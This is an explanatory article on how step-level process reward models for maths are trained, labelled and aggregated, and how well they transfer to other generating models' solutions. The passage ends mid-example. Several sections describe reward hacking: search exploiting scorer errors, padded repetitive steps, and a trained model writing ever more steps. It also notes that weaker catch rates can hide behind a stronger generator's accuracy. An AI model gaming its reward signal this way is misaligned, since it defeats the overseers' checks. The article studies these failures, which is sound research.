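# How step-level reward models fail when the generating model's writing style changes

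## What is a step scorer, and what can change when another model writes the solution?

A process reward model grades a solution step by step, while the older outcome reward model gives one grade to the whole solution. Researchers make both by further training a large language model. They use them to pick the best of several solutions written by another language model, or to supply the reward when they train that other model by reinforcement learning. Some process reward models write a critique before they grade. Discriminative process reward models, or "step scorers" for short, output only the probability that each step is correct.

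People are interested in step-level grading partly for safety reasons. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) argued that it rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, whereas grading the answer alone can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. That argument assumes the scorer works on the solutions people want to check. A step scorer learns from solutions by one or a few models, called its training generators. People then apply it to solutions by another model, often a newer and stronger one that lays out its work differently. Most published tests of scorers on a different model's solutions use mathematics problems and openly released scorers of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about other subjects or larger scorers.

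### A six-line solution

The labelling screen that Lightman and colleagues print shows a small algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. Suppose a model sets the problem up correctly and slips in the last line:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
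5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 7.

The right answer is 14, since 14/35 = 2/5.

To grade line 4, a step scorer takes in the problem and lines 1 to 4, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Lines 5 and 6 play no part. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the general form, here with q for the problem and s for the steps:

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(q, s_{1:t})\big)$$

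The function f is the language model with its adjustable parameters θ, and σ squeezes whatever number comes out into the range from 0 to 1. Training compares each score with a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and adds up a penalty over the T steps of the solution:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. Line 6 has the label 0, so a score of 0.9 there adds −log 0.1, about 2.3, to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds only about 0.1. For the five correct lines, low scores add the most. Training adjusts θ to reduce the total loss over a large collection of labelled solutions.

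Teams get the step score from the network in different ways. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, replaced the part of the network that predicts the next word with two linear layers. They took the score at the last token (a word or word fragment) of each step. Lightman and colleagues kept the network as it was and had it predict a label token at the same position. One pass over the whole solution scores every step.

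A step scorer can lower its training loss by using any feature of the text that helps predict the labels, even if that feature doesn't make a step correct. Such a feature is a surface cue. For example, if the wrong solutions in the training set tended to be long, length helps predict the labels, and the scorer may keep giving long solutions low scores when it scores a model whose correct solutions are also long.

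### Where the labels come from

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. They could see the correct final answer but had no reference solution. To join the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a screening set. The dataset contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of high-school and competition problems.

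One generator, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote all the solutions in PRM800K. They are not a representative sample of its work, because the team selected solutions that reached a wrong answer but that its best scorer at the time rated highly, expecting to learn most from those. Only 14.2% of the solutions end in the right answer, though 73.1% of the individual steps are correct.

Human labelling is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a counting procedure. To label a step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution from that step several times, and each final answer is compared with the known one. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Both are called Monte Carlo labels. If the completer continues the algebra solution after line 5 and reaches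 14 in seven of eight tries, the soft label is 7/8 and the hard label is 1. After line 6, most continuations will report 7, and both labels will probably be 0. The paper's training set contained about 440,000 solutions, labelled using a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight continuations per step.

They also checked 160 steps by hand, all from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. More continuations made the match worse, which they attributed to false positives, since with enough tries some continuation reaches the right answer from a wrong step. With few continuations, chance has a larger effect, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the same procedure could give a different count. If a completer succeeds from some step one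 time in five, there is a 0.8⁸ chance, about 17%, that all eight continuations fail and the step gets the hard label 0.

The remaining option is to have a language model read the solution and mark each step. The accuracy of the marks then depends on that model. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had people check three models' verdicts on long worked solutions, and counted a verdict as correct only if the stated reason was also correct. OpenAI's o1 was correct 96.3% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.6% and GPT-4o 66.8%.

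Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on human, judge and Monte Carlo labels and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the scorer must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. The scorer trained on human labels averaged 56.5, compared with 46.5 for judge labels and 40.1 for Monte Carlo labels, although the human-labelled set was less than a third of the size of the others. The human-labelled solutions also came from a different generator, so comparisons with that scorer don't isolate the effect of the labels. The judge and Monte Carlo labels can be compared more directly because both were applied to the same 860,000 solutions. The Monte Carlo scorer scored higher than the judge-label scorer on GSM8K, 74.0 to 60.9,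 but much lower on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, 19.8 to 36.1.

### What happens after the first mistake

Suppose the algebra solution continues with a seventh line: "So the denominator is 3·7 − 7 = 14." The arithmetic is right but the denominator is wrong, so it is unclear whether the step counts as correct.

Most people who make labels use some version of first-error labelling, which avoids having to decide whether the steps after the first error are correct. In the main phase of PRM800K, a labeller's task ended at the first negative step. Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one labelled 0. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reduces the label of a whole solution to the position of the first error, because a step's correctness may become ambiguous after that point. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for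 Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, define a step as correct only if everything before it is correct too, which makes all later steps wrong. Lightman and colleagues had a practical reason for using first-error labels. Without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct takes a labeller the same work as finding its first mistake. But the scorer then gets no positive example of a solution that goes wrong and recovers, which reasoning models often write.

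Scoring steps also requires a rule, called the segmentation, for where one step ends and the next begins. Zhang and colleagues split the text at every blank line. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to put each step on its own line, which made its solutions easy to split. In both cases the segmentation fits the way the training generator formats its solutions, so the same argument written by another model may be split into more or fewer steps.

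### From step scores to a choice between solutions

The standard way to use and test a scorer is best-of-N: you sample N solutions to a problem, keep the one the scorer ranks highest, and check its final answer. Ranking the solutions requires a single score for each, so a rule has to combine the step scores. Four rules are common, and they can disagree substantially. The scores in this table are invented.

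| Solution | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, each 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 steps, each 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 steps, one in the middle at 0.20, the rest 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The product of the step scores can be read as the probability that every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues chose it over the minimum, though they noted that it is slightly biased against solutions with many steps. The choice made little difference in their test, which used the scores to select one of 1,860 solutions for each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Wang and colleagues used the minimum.

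Zhang and colleagues object to using the product or the minimum of the step scores when a scorer is trained on Monte Carlo labels. Such a scorer predicts at each step whether the final answer will be correct. These predictions all concern the same event and depend on each other, so multiplying them makes no sense. The prediction at the last step already takes the whole solution into account. In their experiments, the last step's score worked best for scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum suited those trained on human or judge labels.

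Taking the mean dilutes the effect of a single bad step among good ones, as the bottom row shows. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that, as a result, a model trained with a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to an overall verdict wrote more and more steps during training.

Best-of-N can miss the damage when a different model writes the solutions, because it depends only on the order of solutions to one problem, usually all from one model. If a new writing style lowered every solution's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change and best-of-N would show no damage, but any fixed cut-off for "good enough" would reject far too many solutions. Best-of-N also checks only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that it ranked the label sources in the reverse of their order at finding mistakes. Picking from eight solutions, the scorer trained on their Monte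 Carlo labels averaged 65.9%, while the one trained on human labels, which was much better at finding mistakes, averaged 64.9%. A majority vote over the eight answers, with no scorer, got 66.2%.

### What another writer brings with it

The most obvious changes are in wording and layout. The sample solutions in Lightman and colleagues' appendix have a recognisable style, with phrases such as "I notice that", "I recall" and "I can use", and one short sentence per line. A scorer trained on PRM800K has seen a great deal of text in that style. Another model might solve the same problem in four bare equations, or in one dense paragraph with a heading.

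The kinds of mistake change as well. In one of the same paper's examples, the generator has to add up test scores for a class of 30 and rewrites 80·20 + 90·8 + 100·2 as 80·(20 + 1) + 90·8 + 100. The scorer caught this error, which is visible in the expression itself. In another example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag, which holds five balls of different colours, into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, but overlooks that Bob then holds two balls of Alice's colour and can return either. The scorer missed this error, because every line reads well and the fault is an omission. If a model rarely made arithmetic slips, a larger share of its mistakes would be omissions like this, and a scorer whose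 training set contained mostly slips would have been trained on few examples of them.

These changes tend to occur together. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a shift in the questions from a shift in the steps, where the steps differ because a model of another family or size wrote them. They illustrate the shift in steps with a puzzle about five numbers and their pairwise sums. GPT-4o analyses and calculates, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sets up equations, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one enumerates briefly and gets the answer wrong. The example reflects what happens in practice, but it is a poor basis for blaming style because the method of solution and the quality of the reasoning differ along with the prose.

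### A label that depends on who finishes the solution

The meaning of the label can also change, though less visibly. A person who marks line 5 of the algebra solution as correct is judging the algebra, so the label holds whoever wrote the line. A Monte Carlo label records whether a particular model, the completer, got to the right answer from that line. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the label as a function of the completer. *SCAN* (2025) concludes that a scorer trained on such labels estimates the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, rather than whether the step is correct.

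A step's label does not always match whether the step is correct. A correct but clever substitution gets a 0 if the completer cannot use it to reach the right answer. A wrong step gets a 1 if the completer corrects the error or reaches the right answer by chance.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice of completer matters. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, on the same set of about 2,000 long worked solutions. Each fine-tuned model then labeled every step of 1,000 solutions written by the Qwen model, using the Math-Shepherd method with hard labels. The two models gave the same label to 79% of the steps. Across ten equal groups of solutions sorted by number of steps, agreement fell as the solutions got longer.

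Differences between the models don't account for all of the remaining 21%. A single completer labelling the same steps twice would sometimes produce different labels, because small counts are unreliable, and only a repeat run would show how often. The two models also differed widely in mathematical ability. When the same scorer picked from eight solutions by each model, the Qwen model got 75% of 500 MATH problems right and the LLaMA model got 39%. Labels from two completers of similar ability might differ less.

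The fall with length is what one would expect if the models differ in reliability per step. Take a completer that gets each remaining step right 95% of the time and one that manages 80%. With three steps to go, each is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, and both return the hard label 1. With twenty steps to go, the stronger one still succeeds at least once with probability 97%, the weaker one with probability 9%. They now usually give opposite labels to the same correct step. (The figures are an illustration and assume that a continuation cannot recover from an error.)

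When someone uses a scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels to score a stronger model's solutions, the scores still estimate whether the old completer could have finished the solution from each step. The stronger model may be able to finish from steps where the old completer would have failed. Human and judge labels do not have this problem, though a judge that cannot follow a step has a similar one.

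### The same scorer on a better model

The share of wrong solutions also changes, and this alone can make a scorer seem to fail. Suppose a scorer catches 70% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 solutions are wrong, the scorer rejects 350 wrong solutions and 50 right ones, so 12.5% of its 400 rejections are false alarms. If a better model writes the 1,000 solutions and only a tenth are wrong, the scorer rejects 70 wrong solutions and 90 right ones, so 56% of its 160 rejections are false alarms.

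Nothing about the classifier has changed. It still catches 70% and still rejects 10%. In general, with w for the share of wrong solutions, c for the catch rate and a for the rate at which the scorer rejects right solutions,

$$\text{share of rejections that are false alarms} = \frac{(1-w)\,a}{(1-w)\,a + w\,c}$$

Suppose the better model's mistakes are also harder to spot, and the catch rate drops to 30%. The scorer then accepts 70 wrong solutions along with 810 right ones, so the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises from 3.6% to 8%.

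| Wrong solutions | Catch rate | Rejections that are false alarms | Accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 70% | 56% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 30% | 75% | 8% |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the scorer loses more than half of its ability to catch a wrong solution. Errors among accepted solutions still fall from 25% to 8%, because the stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions to begin with. Someone who switched from the weaker model to the stronger one and looked only at accepted solutions would wrongly conclude that supervision was going well.

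A change in the share of wrong solutions also makes the scores inaccurate as probabilities. Suppose a scorer's probabilities are exactly right on a training mix in which half the solutions are wrong, so a solution that scores 0.5 is right half the time. If only one solution in ten is wrong in a new mix, and right and wrong solutions otherwise look the same as before, a solution with that score is right 90% of the time. A cut-off at 0.5 would then reject solutions that score just below it, even though nearly 90% of them are right. The gap between training and use could be even wider with PRM800K, because about 86% of its solutions end in a wrong answer.

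Reporting the catch rate among wrong solutions and the false-alarm rate among right ones separately avoids this arithmetic problem. ProcessBench's F1 score combines accuracies measured within each of these two groups, so a change in the mix of right and wrong solutions does not by itself change the score. Overall accuracy and precision (the share of the scorer's verdicts of one kind that are right) do change with the mix, so comparing two generating models on either measure cannot distinguish a worse scorer from a different mix of solutions.

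### What would isolate style

Wang and colleagues found that, when a LLaMA model wrote the solutions to MATH problems, a scorer trained on their automatically labelled data did better than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this partly to a distribution gap, since PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4 and differ from the LLaMA model's, and partly to the size of their own dataset, which was four times larger. The two datasets also used different kinds of labels. Any of these differences could explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

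A clean test of style holds the problem and the reasoning fixed and changes only how the solution reads. In the algebra example, the second version would keep the same six moves in the same order, including the slip from 5x = 6x − 14 to x = 7, but present them in the chatty first-person voice of PRM800K or as bare equations. Labels from people or a reliable judge carry over to the new version. Fresh Monte Carlo labels would be unsuitable, because the completer may continue differently when the prose changes. Someone has to check that the rewriting has not fixed the slip or added a new one, which is a risk when a language model does it. A test of wording should also keep the number of steps constant, since a product of step scores falls with every extra step regardless of wording. A test of layout keeps the words and moves only the line breaks.

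## How much accuracy does a scorer lose on another model's solutions?

Most evidence on how well scorers transfer comes from tests that keep the scorer, swap the generating model, and count how often the selected answer is right. Swapping the model changes the wording, the kinds of mistakes and the success rate all at once, so these tests can show that a scorer does worse on a new model's solutions but seldom show why. Rewriting solutions without changing their reasoning would isolate the effect of style.

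Even "worse" takes some care, because a scorer that picked at random would look better on a strong generator than on a weak one. Suppose a random pick is right on 40% of problems, at least one of 64 solutions is right on 80% (a figure called pass@64), and the scorer's pick is right on 60%. The scorer has recovered half of what there was to gain. On a stronger generator the three figures might be 70%, 90% and 78%. The scorer's picks are now right far more often, but it has recovered only 40% of the possible gain. With S for the accuracy of the scorer's picks, R for a random pick and P for pass@N,

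$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S - R}{P - R}$$

Few of the tests below report all three numbers. A majority vote is a useful second baseline, because a scorer that can't beat it doesn't improve the selection.

### PRM800K and PaLM 2

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) wanted a step scorer for Google's PaLM 2 on MATH problems. They first trained one on PRM800K, whose solutions come from a GPT-4 model. They report that this scorer was easy to exploit, even with plain best-of-N.

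Here, exploiting a scorer means finding wrong solutions that it rates highly. Best-of-N does this without anyone intending it, because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong solution to outscore the right ones. If one sample in a hundred is wrong but gets a top score, 4% of batches of four and 47% of batches of 64 will contain at least one such sample.

Snell and colleagues give no figures for this failure. They suggest that the likely cause was a shift between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's, but they did not test this. Instead they trained a new scorer on PaLM 2's own solutions with Monte Carlo labels, so both the kind of label and the model writing the solutions changed. They got PaLM 2 to write one step per line by showing it four correct solutions from PRM800K. If they also used that prompt in the failed trial, the samples already looked much like the scorer's training data,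 which counts against layout as the main cause.

PRM800K has since done better when used to train other networks. Yang and colleagues had several scorers pick from 64 solutions by their fine-tuned Qwen model. The scorer they trained on PRM800K got 71.2% of 500 MATH problems right, and the one they trained on the Math-Shepherd data got 75.8%. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same two datasets, PRM800K gave the better result on MATH, 81.0% to 77.0%. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used a random fifth of PRM800K together with final-answer labels on other solutions. They report an average improvement of 5.6% over the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scorer when the scores guide a search. Their scorer also has a new design, so the improvement isn't all due to PRM800K, but solutions written by GPT-4 are evidently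 still useful for training scorers to judge other models' work.

The second case in Snell and colleagues is more informative because both sets of solutions come from the same base model. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 to read up to four earlier attempts at a problem and write a new one. A step scorer trained on the ordinary PaLM 2's solutions was less effective on the revised solutions. An outcome reward model trained on the fine-tuned model's outputs did better, and they again name distribution shift as the likely reason.

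That comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the type of reward model. But on the ordinary model's solutions the ranking was reversed, and the step scorer did much better than an outcome model. Outcome grading is therefore unlikely to be better in general, and the more plausible explanation is the match between the training data and the model that wrote the solutions. The outcome model for the reviser could also read the earlier attempts, though this helped it only slightly.

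### Seven scorers and ten generators

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the most pairings of scorer and generator covered here. It applied seven openly released scorers to solutions from instruction-tuned models in two families, Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). The problems came from MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set, and AIME24, the 2024 exams from a hard American school competition.

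| Scorer | Who wrote its training solutions | Network it was built on |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on maths | Mistral-7B |
| RLHFlow-Mistral 8B | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on maths | Llama-3.1-8B |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek 8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Skywork 1.5B and 7B | Llama 2, fine-tuned on maths, and Qwen2-Math | Qwen2.5-Math |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5-Math |

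They used the scores for best-of-N and for two kinds of search. The first, beam search, uses the scorer while the generator is still writing. The generator proposes N first steps, the scorer selects the best few, and the generator continues each of those in several ways. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The second kind runs several beam searches side by side to keep the solutions from becoming too similar. Budgets ranged from 4 to 256 solutions.

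With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, search guided by the Skywork and Qwen scorers improved substantially as the budget grew, while search guided by Math-Shepherd or either RLHFlow scorer did worse than a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, the larger Skywork scorer and both Qwen scorers improved with budget, and the rest did poorly. Liu and colleagues conclude that step scorers generalise badly across generating models.

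The results support a weaker claim. If the trouble lay in particular pairings, one would expect the ranking of the scorers to change with the generator, and it hardly did. Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow scorers disappointed on both generators, which is also what one would see if they were simply weaker scorers. Liu and colleagues supply some evidence for that reading themselves. They fitted a curve to accuracy on MATH against each scorer's measured ability to judge steps, and found

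$$Y = 7.66\,\log(X) + 44.31$$

where X is the judging ability and Y the accuracy of the selected answers. If the logarithm is natural, doubling X goes with about five more points of accuracy, whoever wrote the solutions.

The Qwen scorers learned only from Qwen models' solutions but still helped Llama, so an unfamiliar generator doesn't always make a scorer fail. A scorer can also fail on solutions from the model it is built on, as both RLHFlow scorers did with Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues suspect that the base model still matters, because the Qwen team's scorer trained on PRM800K, which is built on a Qwen maths model, transfers better than scorers built on Mistral or Llama.

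Even good scorers often failed to pick correct answers that the generators had produced. On AIME24, pass@k rose a great deal with larger budgets for both generators, but the accuracy of the selected answers improved only moderately. In a comparison of selection rules on MATH-500, choosing the solution that the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer rated highest gave 83.0% to 85.8% accuracy, depending on how the step scores were combined, while a plain majority vote gave 86.8%. For the Qwen scorer of the same size, the top-rated solution gave 87.4% to 87.8%, and the majority vote gave 87.6%.

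### Matching generators by ability

Liu and colleagues also list each generator's accuracy with a single attempt, with a majority vote, and with the best combination of scorer and method they found. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the majority vote's errors that the scorer-guided method removed.

| Generator | Single attempt | Majority vote | Best scorer-guided result | Vote's errors removed |
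|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 48% |
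| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 | 42% |

From the top Qwen row to the bottom, the scorer's gain over voting shrinks from 29 points to about 5, largely because stronger generators leave fewer errors to fix. But the share of errors removed also falls, from 55% to 36%. The remaining errors may be on harder problems or be harder to spot.

Comparing generators of similar ability across the two families gets closer to the cost of a change of writer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B start from about the same place, at 66.4% and 68.4% with voting. Scorer-guided methods removed 42% of the Llama model's errors and 54% of the Qwen model's. For the smallest model in each family the figures are 45% and 55%. If the best results came mainly from the Qwen scorers, a penalty of about ten percentage points in the share of errors removed would be a fair first guess at what they lose outside their own family.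 They very likely did for Qwen2.5-7B, whose 91.0% came from a 72-billion-parameter scorer, and the only one in the study that large is Qwen's. (With a 7-billion-parameter scorer the same generator reached 88.0%.)

The guess could still be wrong. Two models with equal voting accuracy can differ in how often at least one of their samples is correct, and the Qwen models may have produced a correct sample for more of the problems.

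### Why search suffers more than selection

The best way to use a scorer also depended on the pairing. Best-of-N usually beat search with Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow scorers, but usually did worse than search with Skywork and Qwen.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of decisions the scorer makes. In best-of-N, the scorer's errors matter only once, when it chooses among complete solutions. In search, the scorer decides after every step which partial solutions to keep, and a discarded one is never recovered. If a scorer keeps a sound line of reasoning at 97% of decisions, the chance that it is still in the search after ten decisions is about 74%. At 90% per decision, the chance falls to about 35%.

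In one small case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to find the least positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With the Mistral-trained RLHFlow scorer guiding the search, it reached 220, multiplied it by 3 and answered 660, which is a multiple of 30 but contains a 6. The scorer gave the multiplication step 0.87 and the final line 0.81. With the DeepSeek-trained scorer, the same generator reached the correct answer, 2220, and the final line again scored 0.81.

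Best-of-N can outperform beam search even when the scorer was trained on the generator's own solutions, so its advantage doesn't prove a mismatch between the two models. Snell and colleagues used such a scorer, and beam search still often fell below best-of-N at large budgets. On easy problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew. They attributed this to search exploiting the scorer's errors, in some cases with solutions padded by repetitive steps. Such errors may be more common when the scorer judges another model's solutions.

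Liu and colleagues also found that search worked better than best-of-N for small generators but worse for large ones. They think this is because a strong model no longer needs help choosing each step. Their comparison can't distinguish this from another explanation, that the scorer's ratings of individual steps become less reliable as the generator becomes stronger relative to the scorer.

### The gap between Qwen and Llama

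Yang and colleagues trained a scorer on about a million steps written by their Qwen model, with Monte Carlo labels from the same model. They then had it pick from 64 solutions per problem on MATH-500. The solution it picked was correct for 76.0% of problems when the Qwen model wrote the solutions and 43.6% when their Llama model did. Both generators had learned from the same long worked solutions, which should have made their writing styles more similar.

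Most of the 32-point difference probably doesn't come from the change of generating model. Liu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of the same two base models with a single attempt and no scorer, and their accuracies were 76.8% and 49.8%, a gap of 27 points. The fine-tuning differs, so the figure doesn't carry over exactly, but it shows that a gap of about this size can exist without a scorer.

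A second scorer from the same experiment helps separate the two effects. It was trained on the same Qwen solutions, but with labels from a language-model judge.

| Labels used to train the scorer | Qwen generator | Llama generator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 76.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 |
| Language-model judge | 78.6 | 51.8 | 26.8 |

If both scorers chose from the same samples, the Llama model's samples included a correct answer on at least 51.8% of problems. The Monte Carlo scorer therefore fell at least 8.2 points short of the best possible selection for Llama, compared with at least 2.6 points for Qwen. The extra 5.6 points come from the scorer, not the generator, and are consistent with the concern that Monte Carlo labels depend on what one particular completer could finish. The remaining 26.8 points could be due to a difference in ability between the two generators, or to failures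 that the scorers share because neither was trained on Llama solutions.

The 5.6-point difference is itself uncertain. With 500 problems, its standard error is about 4 points if the four results are treated as independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because the results share the same problems. The same pattern appears when the scorers choose from 8, 16 or 32 solutions, with gaps of 36 to 39 points for Monte Carlo labels and 31 to 32 for judge labels, though these runs aren't independent evidence if the smaller batches overlap with the larger ones.

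In the Qwen column, however, a scorer trained on other models' solutions did almost as well in best-of-N as one trained on the Qwen generator's own. Yang and colleagues trained both with hard Monte Carlo labels. The first, trained on the much shorter solutions in the Math-Shepherd data, got 75.8%, and the second got 76.0%, a difference of one problem in 500. This doesn't show that the first scorer judged individual steps as well as the second.

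### Scorers that carried over

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested transfer to stronger generators directly. Their scorers use a variant of the Monte Carlo label. If r is 1 for a continuation that reaches the right answer and 0 for one that doesn't, the label of a step is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln\big(\text{average of } e^{\eta r}\big)$$

with the average taken over the continuations. As η approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary soft label, and as η grows it approaches the hard label. If two of 16 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1. With η = 2, the value they chose for Mistral's solutions, the label is about 0.29. With η = 10, their choice for DeepSeek's, it is about 0.79.

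A scorer trained on Mistral's solutions raised that model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.4% with a single attempt to 41.3% with best of 64. The team then used a scorer trained on Mistral's solutions to choose among solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a stronger model. Accuracy still rose with N, but more slowly than it had on Mistral's own solutions. They suggest that the scorer gives low scores to steps from which Mistral couldn't have finished the solution, even when the stronger model could. When an outcome reward model chose among the stronger model's solutions, accuracy fell.

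A harder case used OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a model fine-tuned on 14 million maths problems, which gets 66.2% on MATH-500 unaided. This time, the scorer was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Training labels | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularised | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
| Hard | 69.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Soft | 67.5 | 69.3 | 68.3 |

A scorer trained on a weaker model's solutions improved a stronger model's accuracy by about four points. At N = 64, the best scorer removed 12% of the errors left by a single attempt, compared with 17% for the Mistral scorer on Mistral's solutions. That is a fairly mild decline for such a large increase in ability, though the two figures come from different scorers.

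About two thirds of the best scorer's gain came from the first four samples. Going from 4 to 64 samples added 1.3 points for that scorer and slightly reduced accuracy for the hard-label scorer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a scorer rewards solutions for something other than correctness. Some of the flattening occurred even without a change of generator. When the DeepSeek-trained scorer picked from its own training generator's solutions, accuracy rose only from 50.8% with 4 samples to 53.1% with 32.

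The paper compares against a single attempt and other reward models, but not against majority voting. This matters because the scorers that did worse than majority voting in the grid by Liu and colleagues include one built in almost the same way, from Mistral's solutions, automatic labels and a Llama-3.1-8B network. The two papers are compatible, since a scorer can improve on a single attempt and still do worse than majority voting. Neither establishes how such a scorer would compare with majority voting on Mistral's own solutions.

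Yang and colleagues report another favourable case. Their main scorer, trained with judge labels on their Qwen model's long solutions, chose among ten solutions to each AIME24 problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. At most two of the ten were correct by design, so random choice would succeed at most 20% of the time. With the text split at blank lines, their scorer chose a correct solution on 50% of the problems, while three openly released scorers did so on 30% to 33%. Both models produce long traces, however, so the change of model brought little change in style. The test also had only 30 problems, so the lead over the best of the three was five problems.

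### New problems from the same writer

People sometimes cite Lightman and colleagues as evidence that step scorers tolerate a change of distribution. They tested their scorer on more than 200 questions from recent American exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from two mathematics competitions, all published after their model's training data cut-off. Given 100 solutions to each question, the scorer picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for majority voting. Its lead over voting was at least as large as on MATH. They concluded that the scorer can handle a modest shift.

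The test used new physics questions, but the same GPT-4 model wrote the solutions in the one-step-per-line format it had learned, so the scorer was already familiar with the writing style. The result is encouraging for scoring solutions to unfamiliar problems, but it provides very little evidence about how well the scorer handles solutions from unfamiliar writers.

### A grid from 2026

A newer grid, in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), crosses six scorers with three generators, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on MATH-500.

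An average over generators is enough to compare a new scorer with older ones. Measuring how much accuracy a scorer loses on a new generator's solutions requires separate results for each generator, which show whether a scorer that does well on one ranks lower on another. The scorers also have to combine step scores in the same way. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* multiplies the step scores for three of its scorers and takes the minimum for the other three, following earlier practice for each. A product penalises extra steps, so the two groups could change places in the ranking when one generator's solutions vary more in length than another's, even if no scorer has become better or worse at judging a step.

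## Are a stronger model's mistakes harder to detect?

Scorers removed a smaller share of errors from the strong Qwen generators than from the weak ones. This is either because the strong models failed mainly on harder problems or because their mistakes are harder to spot even on the same problem. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing wrong solutions that models of different strength gave to the same problems.

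### Two wrong solutions to one problem

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair of this kind. The problem asks for the probability that the sum is even when Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The sum is even when both choose an odd prime, which happens in 25 of the 36 outcomes, or when both choose 2, which happens in one. The answer is therefore 26/36, or 13/18.

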